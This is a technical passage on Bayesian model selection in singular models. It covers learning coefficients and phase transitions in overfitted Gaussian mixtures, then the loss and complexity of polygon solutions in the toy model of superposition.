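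They also give a test that needs no likelihood. It centres the data, estimates their Fourier transform at one frequency f, and removes the factor from the Gaussian noise. The result should be 1 for one component and cos(Δf/2) for two equal components a distance Δ apart. The test selects the model whose value is closer to the estimate, so Δ must be known in advance. For a related procedure, Liu and Zhang prove that a sample size proportional to 1/Δ⁴ is enough, which matches the exponent in the lower bound.

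*Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models* (Sean Plummer, 2026) gives a general form of this scaling. If the distance between two distributions shrinks like the a-th power of the parameter's distance δ from the singularity, detection depends on nδ^(2a). Plummer leaves a open because finding it requires a local analysis of each model. In the mixture with equal weights, a = 2.

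Unequal weights make detection harder. If the components are a distance Δ apart and one has weight w, the excess variance is w(1 − w)Δ², and the loss is about a quarter of its square. At the same distance, the loss is therefore almost eight times smaller when w = 0.1 than when w = 0.5. *Non-asymptotic detection of two-component mixtures with unknown means* (2013) also uses w(1 − w)Δ² to measure how far a mixture is from a single Gaussian.

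The exponent also depends on which parameters of the single Gaussian are free. Kariya (2026), in *Singular Asymptotics of SPADE in Quantum Source Discrimination*, studies whether the light reaching a detector comes from one point source or two. The brighter source has a known position, and the second has relative brightness ε and lies a distance s away. With Gaussian blur of standard deviation one, the loss of the one-source model is about ε²s²/2. It is quadratic in s because the second source shifts the mean, which is fixed in the one-source model. This is the product loss a²b² again, with λ = 1/2 and multiplicity two. For a slightly misaligned detector that sorts light into modes, Kariya finds that the relevant separation shrinks like n^(−1/2) when the brighter source stays fixed, and generally like n^(−1/4) when the two sources move so as to preserve their common centre.

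If the variance is unknown, the second component is much harder to detect. A single Gaussian can then match the extra variance too, so the first mismatch is in the fourth moment and the loss is of order μ⁸. At μ = 0.5, the loss falls from 0.0136 to 0.00015. Comparing the single Gaussian with a mixture whose components share an unknown variance again gives Δλ = 1, and under the simple rule the crossing moves from 450 to about 75,000 observations.

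*Identifiability and optimal rates of convergence for parameters of multiple types* (2015) proves that fitting one Gaussian too many slows the convergence rate of the estimated components to n^(−1/8) when each component has its own unknown covariance. At that rate, halving the error takes 256 times as much data.

### Splitting inside the two-component model

A statistician could also fit only the two-component mixture and study its posterior. With equal weights and means at −h and h, the excess loss is about ¼(h² − μ²)², which is the loss with two merging wells from the one-parameter examples, apart from the factor ¼. The single Gaussian is at h = 0, the local maximum between the wells, so it is not a separate phase.

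The posterior therefore moves away from h = 0 gradually, at a rate set by nμ⁴. At n = 125 and μ = 0.5, the density at h = 0 is still about 18 per cent of its peak along this line. The two models have even odds at these values, although the posterior of the mixture has not clearly split yet.

The wells at h = μ and h = −μ describe the same distribution with the components swapped, so more data cannot help distinguish them. Plummer tested μ₁ > μ₂ against μ₁ < μ₂ in simulation, and the sum of the two error rates stayed close to one at every sample size. By contrast, the power of a test of one Gaussian against two well-separated components rose with n.

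### A second component the data do not need

If the data come from a single Gaussian, the two models differ only in complexity, and the redundant component adds a penalty of (3/4 − 1/2) log n. At n = 1,000, ignoring constants, the odds against the two-component model are 1,000^(1/4), or about 5.6 to 1. Counting parameters instead would give a penalty of log n and odds of 1,000 to 1.

Numerical integration with Drton and Plummer's priors gives odds of about 7 to 1 against the second component, so the constants matter little here. Sampling noise matters more. The odds fall almost to even if the sample variance is two standard errors above 1, and rise to about 10 to 1 if it is one standard error below.

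The odds grow only as the fourth root of n, so reaching 100 to 1 takes a hundred million observations. The BIC would give the same odds after a hundred. Unlike with rank, the gain in maximised log-likelihood from a redundant component can also grow without limit. Drton and Plummer point out that it can grow like log log n if the means can lie anywhere on the line. Restricting the means to a bounded interval removes this growth.

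The slow rate comes from the prior's mass near coinciding means and zero weights, so a different prior can speed it up. *On choosing mixture components via non-local priors* (2016) multiplies an ordinary prior by a penalty that goes to zero where a component becomes redundant. In this mixture the ordinary odds against the extra component grow like n^(1/4), and a penalty of the right strength doubles the exponent to 1/2. Since λ is usually unknown, the paper also suggests a conservative choice based on the number of parameters per component. Here that choice multiplies the ordinary odds by a factor of order n, which at n = 1,000 raises them from 5.6 to 1 to about 5,600 to 1, again ignoring constants. But such a prior also puts little mass on genuine components that are close together, so detecting them takes more data.

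## Gaussian mixtures with more components than the data need

Statisticians who do not know how many groups the data contain often fit a mixture with a generous number K of components. If the true distribution has only r < K components, the mixture can reproduce it in two ways. The prior on the weights determines which of these receives the posterior mass, and the sample size determines when an extra component starts to improve the fit.

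### Emptied and duplicated components

An emptied component has weight zero, so its other parameters can take any value. A duplicated component has the same parameters as a needed one, and the two can share their weight in any proportion. Let q be the number of parameters of one component apart from its weight, which is one for a Gaussian with known variance and two if the variance is free. Each emptied component adds q dimensions to the set of solutions, and each duplicated component adds one. Drton and Plummer show that for mixtures of binomial distributions with K components, of which r are needed, both kinds of solution form sets of dimension K − r. For Gaussians with unknown variances, the emptied solutions have dimension 2(K − r) and the duplicated ones K − r.

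This count alone favours emptying, but the loss rises at different speeds in the remaining directions. Suppose the prior on the weights is a Dirichlet distribution, with density proportional to p₁^(a−1) ⋯ p_K^(a−1), so that a = 1 is the uniform prior. The loss is quadratic in the weight of a spare component, so an emptied component must have a weight below about n^(−1/2). The prior probability of that is of order n^(−a/2). For a duplicated component, the loss rises as the fourth power of its distance from its twin, so each of its q parameters must agree to within about n^(−1/4), which has prior probability n^(−q/4). A redundant component therefore adds the smaller of a/2 and q/4 to the learning coefficient:

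λ ≈ (rq + r − 1)/2 + (K − r) min(a/2, q/4)

For one-dimensional Gaussians with known variance and a uniform prior, a/2 is 1/2 and q/4 is 1/4, so duplication is cheaper.

Aoyagi derived an exact formula for this case. Let h = K − r + 1, and let j be the largest whole number with j² + j ≤ 2h. Then

λ = r − 1 + (j² + j + 2h)/(4(j + 1))

| Components K | Half the parameter count | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
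|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | | | |
| 2 | 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/2 | | |
| 3 | 5/2 | 1 | 7/4 | 5/2 | |
| 4 | 7/2 | 7/6 | 2 | 11/4 | 7/2 |

A needed component adds 1 to λ and a redundant one adds 1/4, except in the entry 7/6, where this count gives 5/4. The formula requires the weights to sum to one but allows them to be negative. The entry is lower because, with a negative weight, the spread of several nearby components can cancel in the variance. Real mixtures have no negative weights, so this cancellation is impossible and 5/4 is correct. The difference is small but grows with the number of redundant components.

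### The prior on the weights

Rousseau and Mengersen (2011), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, proved that where the posterior concentrates depends on whether a/2 is below or above q/4. If every exponent of the prior is below q/2, the total weight of the K − r surplus components falls below about n^(−1/2), with posterior probability tending to one. If every exponent is above q/2, at least two components merge, and each keeps a substantial weight. The proof compares the prior mass along the two kinds of path to the truth. The prior therefore affects the large-sample result, whereas in regular models its influence fades.

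Two components fitted to data from a single Gaussian show how this plays out with n. Integrating over the distance between the means leaves a posterior density for the weight p that is proportional to

[p(1 − p)]^(a − 1 − q/2)

as long as neither weight is below about n^(−1/2). With q = 1 and a uniform prior, this is [p(1 − p)]^(−1/2), a fixed distribution that does not sharpen with more data. The smaller weight has a mean of 0.18 and is below 5 per cent with probability 0.29, whether n is a thousand or a million. The means move together, but the weights stay undetermined.

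If the exponent a is below q/2, the density rises so steeply near zero that most of its mass lies at the cutoff, which moves towards zero as n grows. The odds of the emptied solutions against the duplicated ones then grow like n^(q/4 − a/2). For q = 1 and a = 0.1 that is n^0.2, so a tenfold increase in the odds takes 100,000 times as much data. Both kinds of solution have zero excess loss and meet where the weight is zero and the means coincide, so this is a crossover towards lower complexity. At exactly a = q/2 the density is proportional to 1/p near zero, and the odds grow only like log n. Rousseau and Mengersen's theorem does not cover that case, and they conjecture that the posterior has no stable limit.

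Their simulations fit two components to samples of 100 to 5,000 observations from one Gaussian. With q = 1 and a uniform prior, both means approached the true one, but the weights remained unstable at every sample size. When the variance was unknown, q = 2, which puts the uniform prior exactly at the threshold. The weights then behaved differently from one dataset to the next. With more parameters per component, one component was effectively empty. *A survey on Bayesian inference for Gaussian mixture model* (2021) reports that in a simulation, the posterior on the number of clusters stopped changing once the exponent fell below the threshold of 0.5.

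A more recent simulation shows duplication in another family. *Bayesian heterogeneous copula mixtures with nonparametric margins* (2026) uses copulas, which describe the dependence between variables separately from their individual distributions. It fits too many Gaussian copulas to data generated from one. Between n = 200 and n = 3,200, the predictive error fell from 0.0055 to 0.0005, but the posterior mean of the smaller weight only moved from 0.23 to 0.20, so the posterior was still dividing one true component between two.

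### One distant component and a close pair

Suppose the true distribution is a mixture of three Gaussians, each with variance one. Their means are −4, 3.5 and 4.5, and their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The statistician compares separate models with different numbers of components.

| Components K | Best fit | Excess loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One Gaussian between the groups | 7.3 | 1/2 |
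| 2 | One for the distant group, one for the pair | 0.0068 | 3/2 |
| 3 | The truth | 0 | 5/2 |
| 4 | The truth, with one redundant component | 0 | 11/4 |

The second component becomes necessary almost as soon as the sample contains observations from both sides, because leaving it out raises the loss by 7.3 per observation. The two-component model's loss is 0.0068 per observation, half of the 0.0136 for a single Gaussian on a close pair with this spacing, because the pair supplies half of the data. Ignoring constants, the third component becomes necessary when n / log n = 1/0.0068, or n ≈ 1,020.

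The prior's extra mass on nearly equal components makes this happen with fewer observations, as it did for the pair on its own, where the odds were even at about 125 observations instead of 450. The distant group gives almost no information about the pair, so about twice as many observations are needed here as for the pair alone. With the same priors as before and a uniform prior on the weights, the odds are even at between 250 and 300 observations.

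The four-component model never becomes more probable than the correct one, but the odds against it grow as slowly as those against a redundant second component. If every K has the same prior probability, the four-component model's posterior probability at n = 10,000 is still about a tenth of the correct model's, ignoring constants.

Transitions generally occur earlier for splits that remove more loss. For a close pair that supplies a share s of the data, with means 2μ apart, the loss is approximately sμ⁴/4, so distance matters much more than share. A pair that supplies a tenth of the data, with means 1.5 apart, has a loss of 0.0060 and becomes visible at n ≈ 1,180 by the simple rule. The pair in the table becomes visible at a similar n, although it supplies five times as many observations, because its means are only 1 apart.

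A single mixture with K = 3 goes through the same change more gradually. While n is small, the third component is redundant, and under a uniform prior it duplicates one of the other two. Separating the duplicates raises λ by 3/4, and the loss falls continuously as they separate, so the change is a crossover. With a prior exponent near zero, the redundant component is empty instead, and the step in λ is close to 1, as it is between separate models. One large mixture with a small exponent can therefore replace a comparison of many models, as Rousseau and Mengersen recommend.

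### The singular BIC for mixtures

Drton and Plummer tested their criterion, the sBIC, on mixtures of four binomial distributions with 30 trials each, equal weights, and success probabilities of 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. They used upper bounds on the learning coefficients because they had no general formula for them. One bound comes from counting free directions, and a tighter one uses Rousseau and Mengersen's argument, which gives 1/4 for each redundant component. They drew 200 samples of each size, n = 50, 200 and 500. Both versions of the sBIC found the fourth component at smaller sample sizes than the BIC did, and the version with the tighter bound did best. The differences in penalty explain this order: at n = 200, the BIC penalty for a fourth component is 5.3, while the penalty under the tighter bound is 1.3 if that component is redundant.

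When mixtures with unknown variances were fitted to a standard dataset, the velocities of 82 galaxies, the BIC gave the most support to three to five components and fell off quickly above that. The sBIC was highest at six, closely followed by five, and stayed fairly high at seven and eight. Its approximate posterior probabilities were closer than the BIC's to those from an earlier MCMC analysis by Richardson and Green, who used a uniform prior on the weights. A redundant component adds at most 1/2 to λ here, compared with 3/2 in the BIC, so a Bayesian should expect a broad posterior over the number of components from 82 observations. The agreement with MCMC does not establish how many groups of galaxies exist, because both calculations assume Gaussian components.

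This example has two parameters per component and a uniform prior on the weights, which puts it at Rousseau and Mengersen's threshold, where emptied and duplicated components carry the same leading-order penalty. Their theorem is only a guide here because one of its conditions fails when the mean and variance are both free, since a small change in the variances can offset a small separation of the means.

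The prior matters more when each component has many parameters. In latent class analysis, each component is a class of people with its own probability of answering yes to each of q questions. For eight questions, Drton and Plummer's bounds give the following penalties for one redundant class.

| Penalty | Added to λ | Odds against the class at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior exponent 1 | 1/2 | 32 to 1 |
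| Prior exponent 4, the threshold | 2 | 1 million to 1 |
| BIC | 9/2 | 3 × 10¹³ to 1 |

With a small exponent, a class can stay empty in the larger model, which then behaves almost like the smaller one, so its marginal likelihood is barely lower. Drton and Plummer therefore advise exponents of at least q/2 for comparing models with different numbers of classes. Rousseau and Mengersen advise the opposite, but for a single large mixture, in which empty components are harmless.

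### Data that no finite mixture fits

So far the true distribution has been a mixture from the model, and the inferred number of components eventually stopped rising. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that it never stops rising if the components' shape is even slightly wrong. They assume that the prior allows every number of components, and that finite mixtures from the model can approximate the true distribution arbitrarily closely but not exactly. Then the posterior probability of any particular number of components tends to zero as n grows.

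The proof starts from the fact that the posterior concentrates on mixtures whose densities are close to the true density. Mixtures with at most k components cannot get arbitrarily close to it, because a limit of such mixtures also has at most k components, and the true density is not a mixture of that kind. So for every k, the posterior probability of k or fewer components becomes negligible once the sample is large enough.

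In terms of free energy, this is a series of transitions without end. Suppose the data come from a Gaussian with variance 1.25 and the statistician uses components with variance one. A mixture with K components has 2K − 1 parameters and can match that many moments of the truth, so each added component leaves a much smaller error. For a true variance of 1 + τ², the excess loss is approximately

ρ^(2K) / (2 C(2K, K)), with ρ = τ²/(1 + τ²)

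where C(2K, K) is the number of ways to choose K objects from 2K. Here ρ = 0.2. The table uses more accurate values of the loss and the rule without constants.

| Components K | Excess loss of the best fit | n at which K + 1 takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0134 | 460 |
| 2 | 0.00015 | 74,000 |
| 3 | 0.0000019 | 8.6 million |
| 4 | 0.00000002 | about a billion |

Each further component needs more than a hundred times as much data as the one before, so the number of components grows roughly as log n. There is no last transition because the loss never reaches zero. The prior's extra mass near coinciding components would make the transitions happen at smaller n but would not stop them.

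If the components are too wide rather than too narrow, as when the true variance is 0.8, adding more of them only widens the mixture. The best fit is then a single component at every K, and the count stays at one however many observations arrive. Cai and colleagues assume that mixtures can approximate the true distribution, which excludes this case.

Their theorem gives no rate, but their simulations suggest that the inferred number of components can rise at ordinary sample sizes. They fitted Gaussian mixtures with unknown variances to between 50 and 10,000 observations, using a geometric prior on the number of components and 100,000 MCMC iterations per dataset. On data from one or two Gaussians, the posterior concentrated on the correct number. On data from one or two Laplace distributions, which have a sharp peak and heavier tails, it shifted to larger numbers as n grew. Mixing only 1 per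 cent of Laplace data into a two-component Gaussian sample produced the same drift.

The same happened with real gene activity measurements from 3,008 mouse brain cells. The posterior captured the accepted number of cell types in a subset of 100 cells, then moved to higher numbers as the subset grew. Cai and colleagues used a very simple component shape, with no correlations between genes, and say their model is for illustration. A more realistic shape would delay the transitions, but it would have to be exactly right to end them.

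The error can look small at a fixed sample size. *A discomfort-informed adaptive Gibbs sampler for finite mixture models* (2025) fitted ten components without correlations to 1,000 observations from four clusters, and all the methods it compared found five clusters. The paper describes this as reasonable for a model that leaves out correlations, but the theorem implies that the result holds only for samples of about that size.

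An upper limit on K does not solve the problem, because the posterior then typically concentrates on the limit, as Cai and colleagues show. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves that, under misspecification, penalised criteria eventually select a number of components whose best fit is as good as any in the candidate set. If every added component improves the fit, that number is the largest one allowed.

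### The Dirichlet process

A Dirichlet process mixture has infinitely many components, so statisticians count the clusters that contain observations. Cai and colleagues describe proofs by Miller and Harrison that typical uses of this model do not recover the true number of components, even when the component shape is correct. The posterior probability of the true number tends to zero as the number of observations grows.

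Extra clusters have a different cause under the Dirichlet process prior, where a new observation can always open a new cluster. The expected number of clusters grows like log n. With a concentration parameter of one, which sets how readily clusters open, it is about 7.5 for 1,000 observations and 9.8 for 10,000. These extra clusters add complexity without reducing the loss, so there is no transition of the kind in the table above. Miller and Harrison recommend a finite mixture with a prior on the number of components instead. That removes the problem when the model is correctly specified, but it does not prevent the extra components caused by misspecification.

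The estimated number of components can be wrong even when the mixture itself is estimated accurately. *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (2026) proves that, in large samples and for every value of the concentration parameter, exactly one component of the process approximates each true component, up to a remaining weight of order n^(−1/2). The paper connects this to Rousseau and Mengersen's threshold. The Dirichlet process is the limit of finite mixtures whose exponent shrinks to zero as the number of components grows, so it always lies on the side of the threshold where extra components empty. But the remaining weight still corresponds to about √n observations, enough to fill several small clusters and make the count wrong.

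*Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) finds that the theorem also applies to finite mixtures built from the Dirichlet process but gives no guarantee for the finite version of a related prior, the Pitman–Yor process.

### Sampling an overfitted mixture

Relabeling the K components of a mixture doesn't change its predictions, so every solution with distinct components has K! equivalent copies. Yamazaki notes in *Asymptotic Accuracy of Distribution-Based Estimation for Latent Variables* that an estimation method can settle on any of them. If an MCMC chain moves between copies, which statisticians call label switching, the average of "the first mean" over the chain doesn't describe any particular component.

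Label switching also affects comparisons between models with different numbers of components. The full marginal likelihood of a three-component model includes six copies of each solution, and that of a two-component model includes two. Estimates from chains that stay in one copy miss this factor of three. In the example with the distant component and the close pair, where each observation adds 0.0068 to the log-odds, a factor of three equals the contribution of about 160 observations.

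Some recent methods count the occupied components, which does not depend on how the components are labelled. *CliPS* (2026) distinguishes the number of components in the model from the number that generated the observed clusters, and recommends a prior that makes the first larger. *Salient Bayesian Clustering for Proportional Data via a Multivariate Beta Mixture Model* (2026) counts the occupied components at every MCMC step, estimates the number of clusters from these counts, and describes the clusters using only the steps whose count matches the estimate. Discarding the other steps makes the clusters easier to interpret but hides the uncertainty about how many there are.

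Chains can also get stuck, for example when a spare component duplicates the distant group at −4 but the data have begun to favour using it for the pair near 4. Hardly any observations lie between the groups, so a component of weight p in the gap lowers the log-likelihood by about np. To cross in small steps, the component must shrink to a weight of around 1/n. In a mixture with one redundant component and q = 1, the posterior probability of a weight this small is about n^(−3/4) under a uniform prior, or 0.6 per cent at n = 1,000. With an exponent of 0.1 it is about n^(−0.05), or 70 per cent. These figures ignore constants, but the contrast is large. A small exponent therefore empties spare components and also keeps them free to move.

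*A fast non-reversible sampler for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) tests chains from deliberately bad starting points by fitting two components to 1,000 observations from one Gaussian. With an exponent of 1, the posterior favours duplication, so all observations start in one component. With an exponent of 0.1, the posterior favours an empty component, so the observations start randomly divided between the two. The new sampler reached the correct behaviour after a few iterations in both cases.

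More data can make sampling harder. In *Bayesian heterogeneous copula mixtures with nonparametric margins*, the effective sample size (the number of independent draws equivalent to the chain) fell as n grew when the components were almost indistinguishable. In that case, the posterior spreads along ridges of nearly equivalent mixtures. The paper attributes the slowdown to the shape of the posterior rather than to the sampler, so running the same kind of chain for longer may be the only remedy when a new component is about to become detectable.

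## Polygons in the toy model of superposition: their loss and complexity

The mixtures and linear networks discussed so far often had more components or hidden units than were needed to represent the truth. The toy model of superposition, by contrast, has too few dimensions for its data, and its solutions differ in how they divide the space. With two hidden dimensions, every solution can be drawn in the plane, and the best known ones are regular polygons. We can find the learning coefficients of most of these polygons by counting directions.

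### A network that compresses its input

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced the model at the AI company Anthropic to study how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is one of c input numbers. The network multiplies the input x by a matrix W with two rows and c columns, which leaves two numbers, and then rebuilds all c inputs from those two:

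f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of c adjustable constants, the biases. The model has 3c parameters.

If only feature i is active, with value x, the two hidden activations are xWᵢ, where Wᵢ is the i-th column of W. The network therefore represents feature i as the vector Wᵢ in the plane. Output j is the dot product of the hidden vector with Wⱼ, plus the bias bⱼ, or zero if that sum is negative. Features whose vectors are at right angles do not interfere, but at most two nonzero vectors in a plane can be at right angles to each other. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has hidden dimensions, so some of the vectors are not at right angles.

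Without the ReLU, superposition never helps, because any overlap between two arrows produces an error in both outputs. With it, an arrow pointing away from the active feature's arrow gives a negative dot product, which the ReLU sets to zero. A negative bias can also remove a small positive overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained such networks on five features of unequal importance. When every feature was active in every input, the network gave two features perpendicular arrows and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90 per cent it arranged all five as a pentagon.

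In those experiments the data distribution changed, whereas Chen and colleagues fix it and study the posterior. They take the limit of extreme sparsity, in which each input has exactly one active feature. That feature is chosen uniformly from the c features, and its value is uniform between 0 and 1.

They define the loss L as the mean squared error of the reconstruction, and the values below follow this convention. Their likelihood is proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), so the expected negative log-likelihood is L/2, up to a constant. Including the factor of one half would not change the learning coefficients, but it would double the n / log n at which any two phases cross.

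### A formula for the loss

The loss has a closed form because each input involves a single number x. Suppose feature i is active and consider another output j, which should be zero. Write g for the dot product of the two arrows and b for the bias of output j. If g is positive and b lies between −g and 0, the output stays at zero until x reaches −b/g and then rises as gx + b. Its contribution to the squared error is

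∫ (gx + b)² dx from −b/g to 1 = (g + b)³ / (3g)

If g is zero or negative and b is not positive, the contribution is zero.

The active feature's own output should equal x. Let a be the squared length of its arrow and b its bias, between −a and 0. The output is zero until x reaches −b/a, which leaves an error of x, and after that the error is (1 − a)x − b. The two integrals add up to

⅓ [(1 − a)² − 3(1 − a)b + 3b² + b³/a² + b³/a]

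We get L by summing over all outputs and averaging over the c possible active features. Chen and colleagues derive similar expressions for positive biases, so their formula covers every parameter setting.

If W and b are zero, the network outputs zero for every input, so L is the average of x², which is 1/3. If c = 6, the biases are zero, and four arrows of length 1 form a cross, every dot product between different arrows is 0 or −1. The network then reconstructs four features perfectly and outputs zero for the other two, so L = (2/6) × (1/3) = 1/9.

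The network can reduce the error on a feature it does not represent by always outputting a small positive constant for it. The best constant is the feature's average value, 1/(2c), which lowers L by 1/(4c²). For six features, the constant is 1/12 and the reduction is 1/144, or about 0.007.

### Squares, pentagons and hexagons

Chen and colleagues define a standard k-gon as a solution in which k arrows have equal lengths, equal biases and equal angles between neighbours, while the remaining arrows have length zero and negative biases. They show that for k from 4 to 8, and any c of at least k, such a solution is a critical point, where the loss has zero slope in every direction. They find the best length and bias by setting the derivatives of the loss to zero.

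Each unrepresented feature adds 1/(3c) to the loss. For each polygon, the table gives the number s of perfectly represented features that would produce the same loss, so L = (c − s)/(3c).

| Corners k | Arrow length | Bias | Worth s in features | L for c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.11111 |
| 5 | 1.170 | −0.282 | 4.763 | 0.06874 |
| 6 | 1.321 | −0.618 | 5.133 | 0.04819 |
| 7 | 1.448 | −0.967 | 5.251 | – |
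| 8 | 1.550 | −1.291 | 5.227 | – |

The pentagon shows why the arrows grow and the biases become negative. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.423. The bias of −0.282 keeps a neighbour's output at zero until x reaches 0.67, and the output then climbs to only 0.14. The same bias keeps the active feature's own output at zero for x below 0.21. The longer arrow compensates by making this output rise faster, and it slightly overshoots to 1.09 at x = 1. A hexagon's neighbours are only 60 degrees apart, so it needs a stronger bias and longer arrows, and an active feature's own output stays at zero until x reaches 0.35.

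Each new corner therefore reduces the loss by less than the one before. Measured as a fraction of the loss from ignoring one feature, the reduction is 0.763 for the fifth corner, 0.370 for the sixth and 0.119 for the seventh. The eighth increases the loss. With eight features, the heptagon that ignores one of them has a loss of 0.1145, compared with 0.1155 for the octagon.

Chen and colleagues mark variants with superscripts. A 5⁺-gon is a pentagon with an unused feature whose bias is 1/(2c) instead of negative, so the model's output for that feature is always 1/(2c). For c = 6, the loss of the 5⁺-gon is 0.06180.

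### What a corner costs

With six features the model has 18 parameters. Rotating all the arrows together leaves every dot product unchanged, so each solution belongs to a curve of equivalent ones. Chen and colleagues find that the loss at the hexagon rises quadratically in the other 17 directions. The learning coefficient λ is half that number, 8.5.

The pentagon leaves one feature unused. That feature's bias can take any negative value, and its arrow can be short rather than exactly zero, because the five corners' biases of −0.282 filter out the small overlaps it produces. The unused feature's three free parameters and the rotation give four free directions, leaving 14 constrained ones, so λ = 14/2 = 7.

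In the 5⁺-gon, the unused feature must have a bias of exactly 1/12 and a zero arrow, because its output now responds to any overlap with the other arrows. Only the rotation remains free, so λ is again 8.5.

This explains why λ rises by 3/2 from the pentagon to the hexagon. The sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias are free in the pentagon but fixed in the hexagon. Standard polygons with k corners, for k from five to eight, have λ = (3k − 1)/2, whatever the number of features. Adding a sixth or a seventh corner therefore raises λ by the same 3/2, although the seventh lowers the loss by less than a third as much as the sixth.

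The 5⁺-gon has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss, so it can dominate the posterior only if the constant terms of the free energy favour it. No loss barrier separates it from the ordinary pentagon, because if the unused arrow is zero, raising its bias from a negative value to zero leaves the loss unchanged, and raising it further to 1/12 lowers the loss.

Permuting the features gives separate copies of each solution. Six features can form 144 different pentagons, counting which feature is left out, and 120 different hexagons. This difference in number changes the free energy by only 0.18.

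### Why the square is harder

At the square, neighbouring arrows have a dot product of zero and the corners have zero bias. The loss formula changes form there, because tilting two neighbours slightly towards each other produces interference but tilting them apart does not. Chen and colleagues show that the loss has a first derivative at the square, but its second derivatives depend on the direction of approach. The loss is therefore not analytic there, so Watanabe's theorem does not apply directly.

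For c = 4, where the square has zero loss, Chen and colleagues compute the second derivatives separately in each region that meets at the square. They obtain 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 as possible learning coefficients.

The volume definition of λ can decide between them, because we can calculate the volume of near-optimal parameters without second derivatives.

With four features there are 12 parameters, or 11 apart from rotation. An error in a corner's length or bias raises the loss quadratically. The four angles add up to 360 degrees, so widening one narrows another, which produces interference. A negative bias can filter that interference only if it is about as large as the change in angle, and a bias that large also raises the loss quadratically. The parameters must therefore stay within about √ε of the square in all 11 directions, so the volume shrinks like ε^(11/2) and λ = 5.5, the largest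 value in the list.

The smaller values come from regions in which the loss does not depend on some of the angles. Each region is narrow in those directions because the biases limit how far the angles can change, and its width there also shrinks like √ε.

Unused features make the square even more complex. A pentagon's negative biases filter out a short unused arrow, but a square's corners have zero bias, so an unused arrow, however short, adds to the output of at least one corner. Only the unused feature's bias remains free, so each unused feature adds two constrained directions. The square has λ = c + 3/2, which is 6.5 for five features in total and 7.5 for six.

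Chen and colleagues say they do not know the theoretical coefficient of the square for c above 4, although their table for c = 5 repeats the range from 4 to 5.5. For c = 6 they estimated it as 5.30 using SGLD, a noisy-gradient sampler. Their chains probably did not spread out far enough. All chains ran for 10,000 steps, but those for the square used a fifth of the pentagon's step size to stop them from escaping to solutions of lower loss.

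The estimates do support one part of the count. Giving an unused feature of the square a positive bias should raise λ by only 1/2, because the feature's arrow already has to be zero. The estimate rose by 0.46 for the first such bias and by 0.44 for the second.

The correction affects the tradeoff between loss and complexity. With five features, the pentagon has lower loss than the square but slightly higher complexity (λ = 7 versus 6.5). With six features, the square has higher loss and higher complexity than the pentagon, so the loss and λ terms favour the pentagon at every sample size above one. The prior can still favour the square in small samples because its arrows are shorter.

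### Dead corners

A square can also lose corners. If a corner's bias is below minus its squared length, its output is zero for every input. Chen and colleagues mark each dead corner with a minus sign, so a 4⁻-gon reconstructs three features and a 4⁻⁻-gon two. For six features, the loss with φ dead corners and σ positive biases on unused features is

L = (2 + φ)/18 − σ/144

Dead corners make the solution much simpler. If all four are dead, the network outputs zero throughout a region of parameter space, so λ = 0. With one live corner, the loss fixes only its length and bias, and the other arrows can point anywhere in the opposite half-plane, so λ = 1. Two live corners at an angle of 90 degrees or more give λ = 2, provided the dead arrows point away from both.

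With three live corners, λ jumps to 5.5. The live arrows leave only one direction in which a dead arrow causes no interference.

The table lists all 18 families of solutions that Chen and colleagues classify for c = 6. Where a cell has several numbers, they are for zero, one and two positive biases on unused features, respectively. The estimates come from their SGLD runs and have standard deviations as large as 1.5.

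| Solution | λ by counting, no positive biases | Estimated λ | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, four dead corners | 0 | 0.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.333, 0.326, 0.319 |
| Square, three dead corners | 1 | 1.0, 1.6, 1.9 | 0.278, 0.271, 0.264 |
| Square, two dead corners | 2 (neighbouring corners) | 1.7, 2.1, 2.6 | 0.222, 0.215, 0.208 |
| Square, one dead corner | 5.5 | 3.0, 3.4, 4.1 | 0.167, 0.160, 0.153 |
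| Square | 7.5 | 5.3, 5.8, 6.2 | 0.111, 0.104, 0.097 |
| Pentagon | 7 | 7.7, 9.9 | 0.069, 0.062 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.048 |

The estimated coefficients generally rise as the loss falls, the pattern Chen and colleagues emphasise. The counted coefficients follow the same pattern except at the square. In a plot of the counted values against the loss, the lower-left edge runs through the solutions with zero, one and two live corners, then the pentagon and the hexagon. The first two features each raise λ by 1 and lower the loss by 1/18. Going from two perfect features to a pentagon raises λ by 5 and lowers the loss by 0.153, which is just over half as much per unit of λ. Going from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers the loss by only 0.014 per unit.

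Some entries in the table have no learning coefficient in the strict sense. When a solution combines a dead corner with a positive bias on an unused feature, the slope of the loss along the unused arrow is proportional to the sum of all the other arrows. Chen and colleagues let the length of a dead corner vary freely, but the slope is zero only where the other arrows sum to zero. Even there, the dead arrow can change without affecting the loss, and a small matching change in the unused arrow then lowers it. These solutions are saddles, like the low-rank solutions of linear networks, and their estimated coefficients only describe how far a short sampling chain moved.

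### Proofs, numerical checks and conjectures

The loss formula is exact, but the lengths and biases of the polygons are numerical solutions of exact equations. The coefficients for five to eight corners and for the 5⁺-gon depend on second derivatives that Chen and colleagues evaluated at those solutions. They do not know whether polygons with positive biases on unused features are equally well behaved in general. They also do not claim to have found every critical point, so the table could be missing a low-loss solution.

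For c > 8 features, they conjecture, but do not prove, that a polygon using all c features exists when c is a multiple of 4 and not otherwise. The equations had no suitable solution for any c from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of 4, and plots for multiples of 4 up to 204 always showed a solution.

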